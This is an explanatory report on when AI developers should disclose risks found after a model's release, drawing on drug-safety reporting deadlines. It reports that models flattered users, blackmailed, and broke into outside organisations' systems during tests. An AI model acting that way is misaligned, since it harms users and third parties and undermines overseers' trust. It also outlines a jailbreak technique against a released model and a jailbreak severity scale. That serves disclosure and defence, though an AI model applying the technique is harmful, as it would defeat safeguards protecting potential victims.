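# When AI developers should disclose risks found after a model's release, and to whom first

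## What developers find after release, and what disclosing it involves

Post-release disclosure is the reporting of risks that an AI developer discovers only after releasing a model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. After release, user complaints, outside researchers' attacks on the model, or staff reviews of old logs sometimes turn up evidence that the model is more dangerous than the company had told its users or the authorities. Such evidence is a post-release finding. The developer may disclose it privately to a chosen party (notification), disclose it to everyone (publication), or do one and then the other.

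All developers can expect such findings. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve existing systems for reporting AI faults and incidents, argues that developers cannot identify every critical flaw themselves, particularly when customers use models in ways nobody considered during development. Software companies and drug makers have faced the same problem for decades and work to deadlines, which are mostly set by custom in software and by law in medicine. Practice at AI companies is much newer. After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was still establishing a regular process "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it".

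### Safeguards, jailbreaks and incidents

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from causing harm. Most large models have several. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists training the model to behave safely, controls on who can use it, monitoring after the fact, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these measures, often by adding text around a forbidden request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper by Ben Hayum for the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works for many kinds of request, and nonuniversal if it works for only one or a few.

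Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A jailbreak that a researcher has only written down is a vulnerability, and it becomes part of an incident when somebody uses it to break into a hospital's computer systems. Laws that oblige developers to report incidents define them more narrowly. The broadest term Longpre and colleagues use is "flaw", which covers anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety or other undesirable effects of a system. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, had earlier measured flaws against the model's stated purpose and scope. A post-release finding is measured against what the developer had told people, so a model that works exactly as intended can still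 give rise to one if the developer described it wrongly.

### Six kinds of finding

The simplest finding is a behaviour fault in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. No attacker was involved. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from pre-launch tests had looked good and the small group of trial users had liked the update. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and went ahead.

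By contrast, finding a way past a model's safeguards usually takes deliberate effort. CNAS recounts that within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute. Findings of this kind keep coming because attack methods improve while a released model stays in use. In January 2026 Anthropic had recorded no universal jailbreak of its defences in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a stronger attack method that needs only the model's replies. The attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses, distorts the text at random until some get through, and uses the share that succeed as a score. The attacker then removes the distortion step by step while refining the attack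 text to keep the score up. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The comparison is loose because the models came from different companies, but an honestly reported test result can evidently go out of date in weeks.

There are few good public examples of a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for. The closest comes from before a release. Anthropic conceded that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first let its own staff use Claude Mythos Preview. The most worrying behaviour appeared in the staff's complex everyday work, not in the company's test suite, and it concerned the model's inclinations at least as much as its abilities. Testing can also miss risks that emerge after release, because tests cover only the abilities that someone thought to look for, and new techniques can draw more out of an old model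 than its developer measured.

Misuse in progress means people are already using the model to do harm. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report documented patterns of abuse that the company's staff had detected and the action they took against the people responsible.

People harmed by a developer's model may never have been its customers. In July 2026 OpenAI established that its models had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The models included one that was already released and one that was not, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test.

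The last kind is an error in the developer's earlier safety claims. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed the gap in August 2026. It also revised an earlier risk rating, as a security blogger noted in a commentary on the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An error like this changes how far outsiders can rely on the developer's old assurances, even if the model is the same.

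One finding can fall into several categories. A jailbreak becomes misuse once criminals use it, and harm to an outsider may be the first sign of an ability the tests missed.

### Seven points on a timeline

How long a company took to disclose something depends on which two moments one compares. In an invented example, a company ships an update on 3 March that accidentally switches off a filter against requests for malware, but only for customers who reach the model through one reseller.

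| Point | What happens | Date in the invented case | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The filter stops working | 3 March | 0 |
| Detection | An engineer notices malware code in a log | 2 June | 91 |
| Confirmation | Her team reproduces the failure | 5 June | 94 |
| First private notification | The company tells the reseller | 6 June | 95 |
| Fix | The company restores the filter | 9 June | 98 |
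| First public notice | The company posts two sentences on its website | 16 June | 105 |
| Full account | The company publishes the cause, the extent and the remedy | 14 July | 133 |

The delay can be measured accurately in several ways. The company told the reseller within four days of noticing the problem, or within one day of confirming it. The public heard nothing for 105 days. Customers waited 133 days from the event, or 42 days from its detection, to learn what went wrong.

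The 91 days before detection reflect how well the company monitors its own systems, while the days after confirmation reflect its decisions about whom to tell. A company with poor monitoring could meet every deadline that runs from confirmation and still leave people exposed for months.

Confirmation is the hardest of the seven to define. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. One missed email, for example, does not mean a spam filter is faulty. For many faults, a developer needs enough cases to show a pattern, but a few outcomes are so unacceptable that a single case is enough. Deciding how much evidence a given fault needs takes judgement, and a company that would rather wait can always ask for more data.

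The points do not always come in this order. Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in at its own company before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A fix may also come before anyone understands the cause, or never come at all.

### Who may hear, and what they can do about it

Outsiders affected by an incident usually need to know about it most urgently, so that they can search their records for traces of an intrusion, change passwords and repair the damage. They may also have no other way of finding out. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests in which it deliberately ran the models without cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

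Businesses that build on the model can return to an older version, switch off a feature or warn their own customers. But models are built into prominent products and services, often without the public's knowledge, and Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that this makes it difficult to list every firm that might benefit from a report.

Other developers' models often have the same weakness, and those developers can check for it. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. But Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports do not share them with others by default, so whoever discovers a widespread flaw must write to each developer separately.

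Governments can do things that no company can do alone. Hayum, in the CNAS paper, wants US agencies to reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry, and help likely targets strengthen their defences. Governments can also compel companies to act. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic responded by temporarily withdrawing it from everyone. Any developer considering telling a government early will have that episode in mind.

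Users who learn of a fault can stop relying on the model for a particular task or recheck what it told them. Someone who made a personal decision on GPT-4o's advice while the model was flattering users had good reason to reconsider it, but could not have known that without learning of the fault.

The public includes all of these people, together with researchers, journalists and legislators who can hold a company to account and whose scrutiny can be useful to it. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the private reasoning of Mythos Preview to the software that scored it in about 8% of training episodes of one type, and that the error had also affected two earlier models. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained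 against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* compared the report with the earlier system card for one of those models, which had mentioned only a separate and much smaller error. Because Anthropic had disclosed the error, the article could also propose inspecting 100 random samples, which would probably have caught it.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send requests to it over the internet. When the developer changes the model, it changes for everyone. OpenAI adjusted GPT-4o's standing instructions late on a Sunday to reduce the model's flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

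Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, and run a private copy. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stress that such a release is irreversible. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which will deter casual users, but determined ones can keep their copies or post them elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot be sure that people will adopt it. Some people will instead remove a model's safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper (2025) found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly retrained to lack them.

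Whether a model is hosted or has open weights affects disclosure mainly by determining whether secrecy can give the developer time to repair every copy in use. The developer of a hosted model may need only a few days to do this, though some faults take much longer. Anthropic needed several months to develop a remedy for a tendency towards blackmail in its models. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair every copy however long it keeps a fault secret, so it needs another reason for secrecy, such as giving likely victims time to protect themselves.

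Users generally cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, and outsiders can no longer reproduce a fault once the developer has fixed it, as Cattell and colleagues observe. The developer can therefore fix the model without telling anyone, and outsiders may never be able to establish what happened. By contrast, anyone can still examine an old open-weight model.

### The conflict over publication

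Publishing a finding helps people protect themselves, but it can also help attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build a working attack from a public report of a software vulnerability, or even from the patch that fixes it. But the company also writes that the security community has long held that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible publication, and the US government takes the same position.

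That belief grew out of ordinary software, where thousands of administrators can install a patch as soon as they read about a flaw. It applies poorly to the exact text of a jailbreak for a hosted model, because only the developer can fix the model and most readers can do little with the text except use it. If the same jailbreak works on other companies' models, one developer's fix leaves the rest exposed, and Longpre and Appel warn that transferable flaws make it riskier to report before a fix is in place.

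Disclosing other findings helps attackers much less. Knowing that a chatbot flatters people is useful to its users and almost nobody else. Disclosing that a filter is off invites abuse until the filter is repaired, but after that, secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation. Misuse in progress is difficult to disclose because warning potential victims also alerts the culprits that someone has noticed them.

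A developer can sometimes ease the conflict by disclosing that a problem exists without giving its details. For example, it can announce that a jailbreak exists and which uses of the model it affects, but withhold the prompt. Even this announcement is of some use to attackers, because they learn that there is something to find.

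## Deciding when the clock starts: the rules of drug safety

Drug regulators require a company to report a suspected harm from its drug within days, even if it is not yet sure that the drug was the cause.

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, exists because the trials before approval are too small to reveal rare side effects. A reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people. The US regulation, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". It also provides that a report need not be an admission that the drug did harm, so a company can report early and still dispute the cause. For events from a study, however, the company must send an urgent report only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible,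 presumably because researchers record so many illnesses that have nothing to do with the treatment.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets the international standard for when the clock starts. ICH is the council in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The guideline took effect in the EU in March 2026, and EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) gave companies until 18 September to adapt. Older EU guidance still covers the local details until EMA revises it.

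### One case, step by step

Suppose a company sells an arthritis tablet in the United States and Europe. On 1 June a nurse calls the contractor that runs the company's helpline and mentions that "a few patients" taking the tablet have had liver trouble.

Under the guideline, a valid report needs four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. The nurse's report has all of these except an identifiable patient, so it is not yet valid and the company has to ask for more information.

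On 4 June the nurse rings back and says that one of the patients, a woman of 58, was admitted to hospital with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. Her age or sex alone would have been enough to identify her, because the purpose is only to establish that a real person exists. The nurse could have asked to remain anonymous. Neither a username on a website nor a story heard from a colleague would have been enough.

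The clock started when the contractor had the information, so day zero is 4 June. By the time the company's own safety department reads the contractor's note on 9 June, five of the company's 15 days have gone.

The company now decides whether the event is both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if doctors judge that it could require treatment to prevent one of these. The woman was in hospital, so hers is serious. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only something milder or more general. This tablet's label mentions hepatitis. In a nearly identical example in the US regulation, hepatic necrosis is unexpected if the label lists only hepatitis, because necrosis is more severe. Under the international guideline, a company that cannot decide must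 treat the event as unexpected.

The report is due by 19 June even though nobody has shown that the tablet harmed the woman, who may already have had a liver disease. If the hospital sends biopsy results on 24 June, a new 15-day period begins for a follow-up report, but a correction of the company's own typing error doesn't start one.

### The deadlines

The 15-day rule is one of several deadlines. EMA's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025) gives the EU deadlines for individual cases. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) gives the deadline for emerging safety issues, which are problems so serious that the authority may need to act and warn patients immediately.

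| What the company has | Where | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious and unexpected event | US | 15 calendar days | First receipt of the information |
| Any other event | US | Quarterly reports for three years after approval, then yearly ones | The calendar |
| A serious suspected reaction, expected or not | EU | 15 days | Receipt of the report |
| A non-serious suspected reaction | EU | 90 days | Receipt of the report |
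| A fatal or life-threatening unexpected reaction in a clinical trial | EU | 7 days | The trial sponsor's awareness of the reaction |
| An emerging safety issue | EU | 3 working days | The company's conclusion that the problem meets the definition |

For deaths in trials, the older international guideline E2A lets the company send what it has by day seven and the rest within another eight days. A short deadline is easier to meet if the first report may be incomplete.

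The shortest deadline, three working days, is the easiest to delay because it starts only after the company itself has established that it faces an emerging safety issue. A slow or reluctant company can spend months establishing this without being late. By contrast, a nurse's phone call starts the 15-day clock whether or not the company agrees.

For individual cases, by contrast, regulators can measure lateness. Each report includes the date the company received its latest information, and EMA counts the days from then until the report reached its database. Since September 2025, EMA has sent companies monthly lists of their late reports, starting with the 20 companies that submit the most reports. If a company files a serious case on day 14, but the report is rejected for a technical error and refiled on day 16, it counts as late. AI developers' incident reports seldom allow this calculation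 because they often omit the date somebody first knew of the problem.

### From single cases to public warnings

A case report goes to the regulator, though it proves very little. Regulators and companies then search many reports for signals. A signal is information that suggests a possible new link between a drug and a harm, or a change in a known link, that is likely enough to deserve checking. They decide only after that whether to warn the public.

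One common way to find signals is to compare proportions. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about the arthritis tablet, 30 of which mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 500 of which mention it. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so liver failure appears six times as often in reports about the tablet. This doesn't mean the tablet carries six times the risk, because the database covers only people who reported something and can't show how many took the tablet without trouble. EMA therefore wants staff to apply scientific judgement as well, because some high ratios need no investigation and some drugs need investigating even though their ratios look normal.

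The three kinds of information become public at different times, and the timing in the United States has changed recently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released case reports quarterly until 2025, when it began publishing them daily, according to Ophthalmology Management's *FDA Begins Real-Time Reporting of Adverse Event Data*. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system that publishes reports in real time for all the products it regulates. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the launch did not change what companies must submit.

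Signals come out more slowly. A 2007 law requires the FDA to post a list of them every quarter, and FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a drug's listing means only that the agency is evaluating a possible risk. The entry stays up until the agency or the company acts, or the agency decides that no action is needed. In the EU, signals appear on the agenda of EMA's safety committee, which is usually published on the Monday of its meeting, and the committee's recommendations follow within a month, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). If the committee wants more data, the company usually has two months to supply them, and the committee takes another 60 days to assess them.

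Public warnings have no comparable timetable. The regulator may change the label, write to doctors, restrict the drug or withdraw it when it thinks the evidence is good enough. If a signal needs extra data, the warning can easily come half a year after the first suspicion.

Real-time publication has blurred the separation, since anyone can now read a raw report before a regulator has assessed it. BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* quotes the agency's caution that reports reflect "only the reporter's observations and opinions", but it is unclear how many readers will heed that caution.

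### Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows where these rules fail. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck's VIGOR trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Claire Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

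Vioxx might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them. Merck favoured the second explanation, but nobody could tell from the trial which was right because no group had taken a placebo. In 2005 the journal's editors said the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which raised that group's total from 17 to 20, against 4 in the naproxen group. The authors replied that the three had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance.

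Information about the heart risk was added to the Vioxx label in April 2002, two years after Merck first announced the trial's preliminary results. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a new trial, APPROVe, compared it with a placebo in about 2,600 patients. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group.

Estimates of the harm differ widely. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, first put the excess at about 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. In the *Lancet* in 2005, Graham and colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease. The higher figures come from applying the risks found in Merck's trials to everyone who had taken the drug, and Merck disputed them. There is also disagreement about when the danger should have been clear. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled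 the trials in 2004 and concluded that by the end of 2000 they already showed about twice the risk of a heart attack, a conclusion Merck also disputed.

The 15-day rule could have done little here. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one in a 70-year-old patient has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. The evidence came from comparing groups of patients. Under the international guideline, companies should inform the authorities of such findings "as soon as possible", with no set number of days. The FDA and the readers of a leading medical journal already knew the VIGOR figures by the end of 2000, but there was no deadline for deciding what they meant.

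### Missed reports and false alarms

Even where case reports are useful, most side effects are never reported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. A regulator who receives 60 reports may therefore be dealing with 60 cases or with 1,000. Companies must pass on the reports they receive, but doctors in many countries have no duty to tell them about side effects.

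Public warnings can also cause harm. In October 1995 a British safety committee warned that several newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older ones. The absolute risk was still small, and lower than the risk in pregnancy. Many women stopped taking the pill anyway, and the number of abortions in England and Wales rose by about 13,600 the following year. Researchers have linked much, though not all, of the increase to the warning.

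Patients became 11% to 12% more likely to stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, after the British press widely covered a dispute over the drugs' side effects in late 2013 and early 2014, even though no regulator had issued a warning. Anthony Matthews and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2016 that more than 200,000 people had stopped as a result, which could lead to over 2,000 additional heart attacks and strokes within ten years.

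In both cases, publicity caused the damage. A mistaken private report to a regulator wastes some staff time, whereas a mistaken or badly worded public warning can lead to deaths. This is the best argument for starting the deadline for private reports on thin evidence while requiring stronger evidence before publication. The argument is weaker where people can easily protect themselves, for example by checking a chatbot's advice with a pharmacist.

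### A day-zero rule for models

A rule for AI developers could keep the four elements but replace the patient:

> Day zero is the first day that anyone working for the developer, including a contractor, has all four of these: a source whom staff can question or a record they can re-examine; the name of the model or product and the approximate date it was used; at least one specific conversation, test run or log entry; and a description of behaviour or harm that, if accurate, would show that the model is more dangerous than the developer had told users or authorities.

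The clock can start before the developer has reproduced the problem or found its cause. The number of days the developer then has to disclose the finding should depend on how dangerous it would be if true.

What a developer has already told people about its model corresponds to a drug's label, which is used to judge whether an adverse event was expected. The analogy is imperfect because regulators approve drug labels, while developers write their own system cards. A developer could state that its model "may produce harmful content" and then call every finding expected. The drug rules prevent this fairly well. A general entry on the label does not cover a more specific or more severe event, and a warning about a whole class of drugs does not automatically make an event expected for one of them. Similarly, a general warning about harmful content should not cover a particular prompt that reliably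 produces instructions for a nerve agent.

Someone posts on social media that a chatbot gave a friend dangerous advice about medication. The friend is anonymous and there is no transcript. A complaint this vague does not start the clock, but the developer should reply and keep a record of the reply. If the friend sends the conversation four days later, that day counts as day zero.

A researcher emails the developer a prompt that makes a named model write working malware, together with the output. The email contains everything needed to start the clock, so day zero is the day it arrives, even if it sits unread in a general support inbox for two weeks. The same rule applies to the invented case of the malware filter that failed on 3 March. The engineer who noticed malware in a log on 2 June had a record, a product and a specific instance, so day zero is 2 June, even though her team didn't confirm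 the problem until 5 June. If the reseller had spotted the malware in May, day zero would depend on whether the reseller was acting for the developer. US drug law avoids this problem by letting distributors pass a serious case to the company that holds the approval instead of reporting it themselves, but they must do so within five days.

After an update, an automated check of a model's logs might find that the share of conversations in which it encourages people to stop taking prescribed drugs has risen from 0.2% to 0.6%, in weekly samples of 100,000 conversations. Chance cannot plausibly explain the rise, which is about 14 times the standard error of the difference, but a change in who uses the model might. No single conversation would have worried anyone, since the old model occasionally did the same.

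This last case resembles Vioxx, and the developer should not be able to postpone day zero until it has explained the pattern. Before release, it could set a threshold for each important measure, and day zero would be the day the measure crosses it. For patterns nobody thought to measure, day zero could be the day an employee first describes the pattern in writing, but that gives staff a reason not to write things down. I expect thresholds to work better, and developers are well placed to set them because, unlike a drug regulator, a developer of a hosted model knows how many conversations went well.

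Logs raise a difficulty that drug companies rarely face. If a patient describes a side effect on a company's own website, the international guideline starts the clock when the patient posts it, even if nobody has read it. Applied literally to a chatbot, this rule would start a clock at every bad conversation, since all of them are stored on the developer's computers. It makes more sense to start the clock when a user submits a complaint form or clicks a button to report a bad answer, and to start it for ordinary logs when a person or an automated monitor flags something. A developer could then avoid starting the clock by not checking its logs, so the rule would need a minimum schedule for screening them. The drug guideline effectively sets such a minimum by requiring companies to check their own sites often enough to meet the reporting deadline.

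### Three objections

Many AI harms have no identifiable victim. Nobody may ever know who acted on a flattering answer, and when Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations, a protection was missing but there was no known injury. Drug safety rules already make an exception for near misses. If a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription before the patient takes it, some countries still require a report. For such reports, EMA does not require an identifiable patient, normally one of the four elements. A conversation that should have passed through a filter but did not is a similar near miss.

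The medical test for "serious" transfers less well to AI. It depends on what happened to the patient and expressly excludes an event that might have been fatal had it been worse. By that test, a jailbreak that no criminal has used would not qualify. AI developers have to grade findings by what could plausibly happen, which involves far more guesswork than checking whether somebody went to hospital.

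Models change much faster than drugs, which is an objection to applying drug rules to them but also a reason to record the version carefully. A drug's active substance stays the same for decades, while a developer may replace a chatbot's model or its standing instructions within a week, well inside a 15-day deadline. US case reports on drugs include the lot number, the dates of treatment, whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped and whether it returned when the patient started again. A developer can test whether a problem returns much more safely than a doctor can, by running the same prompt on the old and new versions, provided it has kept the old one. Developers should still report a fault they have repaired, because users may have relied on the faulty version and related models may have the same weakness. Drug regulators similarly assume that a safety signal generally applies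 to every product with the same active substance, including other companies' generic copies.

Finally, reports could swamp the authority. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 leads to a valid report, its developer would file 365,000 reports a year. That is a lot for a new office with a few dozen staff, but FDA has handled far more. It processed about six million reports a year in seven old databases, which cost some $37 million to run, or about $6 a report, excluding pay for the staff who read them.

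The volume of reports is manageable mainly because most are not urgent. US drug companies must report an event within 15 days only if it is both serious and unexpected, and they send the rest in batches. EMA asks companies to keep less urgent matters out of the three-day channel, which "should not be saturated". An AI authority could likewise collect individual reports of the most serious findings and quarterly counts of everything else, with duplicates removed. The developer would still have to keep the underlying records, as US drug companies must for ten years, so that an inspector could check how it had sorted them.

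Regulators can also drop a duty that proves unhelpful. Drug companies in the United States once had to send an urgent report when a known side effect became more frequent, but the FDA abolished this requirement in June 1997 (Federal Register, 1997). The duty might be worth keeping for AI models, because developers can count how often a fault occurs, and a known fault that suddenly becomes three times as common may be the first sign of a bad update.

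## Grading how dangerous the finding is

How fast a developer should act on a finding, and whom it should tell, depend on how much damage the finding could do. Suppose a developer learns of two jailbreaks at the same time. One makes a model explain a hacking technique from a textbook, and the other lets a beginner attack hospital computers. If the developer treats them alike, it will either report trivial findings to the government or leave the hospitals exposed. The developer needs to grade each finding at the start, even if it has little evidence, and can revise the grade later.

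Drug companies use a legal definition of "serious" to sort their cases. AI developers had no shared equivalent in June 2026, when a leading model was offline for almost three weeks because of a disagreement over one jailbreak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, but gave Fable 5 stronger safeguards so that the public could use it. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

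By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got past the safeguards and obtained information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

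On Friday 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The department's order arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order did not explain the danger in any detail.

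Talks in Washington had deadlocked by the following Tuesday. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because the classifier only recognises the request. It does not protect against undiscovered techniques.

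### Two readings of Amazon's report

Both sides accepted that Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, but they disagreed about how useful it was to an attacker. Amazon's researchers had used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, it found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

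Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. According to CNAS, the administration described it as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility is a good reason to take the report seriously, but it doesn't show how much damage the jailbreak could do. The two sides also disagree about Anthropic's first reaction. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company called the report "not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the matter.

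Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, which Anthropic reviewed with Amazon and the government. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because one exploit does not show what else a determined attacker could have done with it. But the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor, but the response to it was disruptive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity industry, whose staff were starting to use such models to find and repair flaws.

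### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, graders score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
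| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | The technique is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to use and still help an expert hacker. If it produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which three are real, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs the expertise to identify them.

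The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

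Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale if each point multiplies the risk. If each point triples it, for example, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three criteria carries 81 (3⁴) times the baseline risk, and so does one that scores 1 on all four. Both get the same level, although the first could give an expert a formidable weapon and the second would give any user only slight help.

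The draft partly addresses this by letting graders raise the calculated level, but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; a fix is unlikely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unresolved findings.

For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to monitor the main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. The promise has the same weakness as the three-day deadline in European drug safety, because it takes effect only after the company reaches its own conclusion. It also covers repair but not disclosure.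 Anthropic separately commits to notifying the government quickly of "significant" jailbreaks, but it doesn't specify a number of days or a CJS level.

Because discoverability is one of the criteria, disclosing a finding can change its grade. A technique that a researcher reports in confidence can score 0 for discoverability, but it gets the full score once somebody posts it online. Before publishing anything, a developer should therefore work out what the grade will be afterwards.

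### How the same output can become harmless

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use to keep logs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool can. The jailbreak gets a severe grade because the attacker would have a way into countless systems whose owners knew nothing about it. A jailbreak that produced the same finding today would get a grade of CJS-0, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

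A serious jailbreak may become minor within weeks if a competitor releases an equally capable model with fewer safeguards. A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison.

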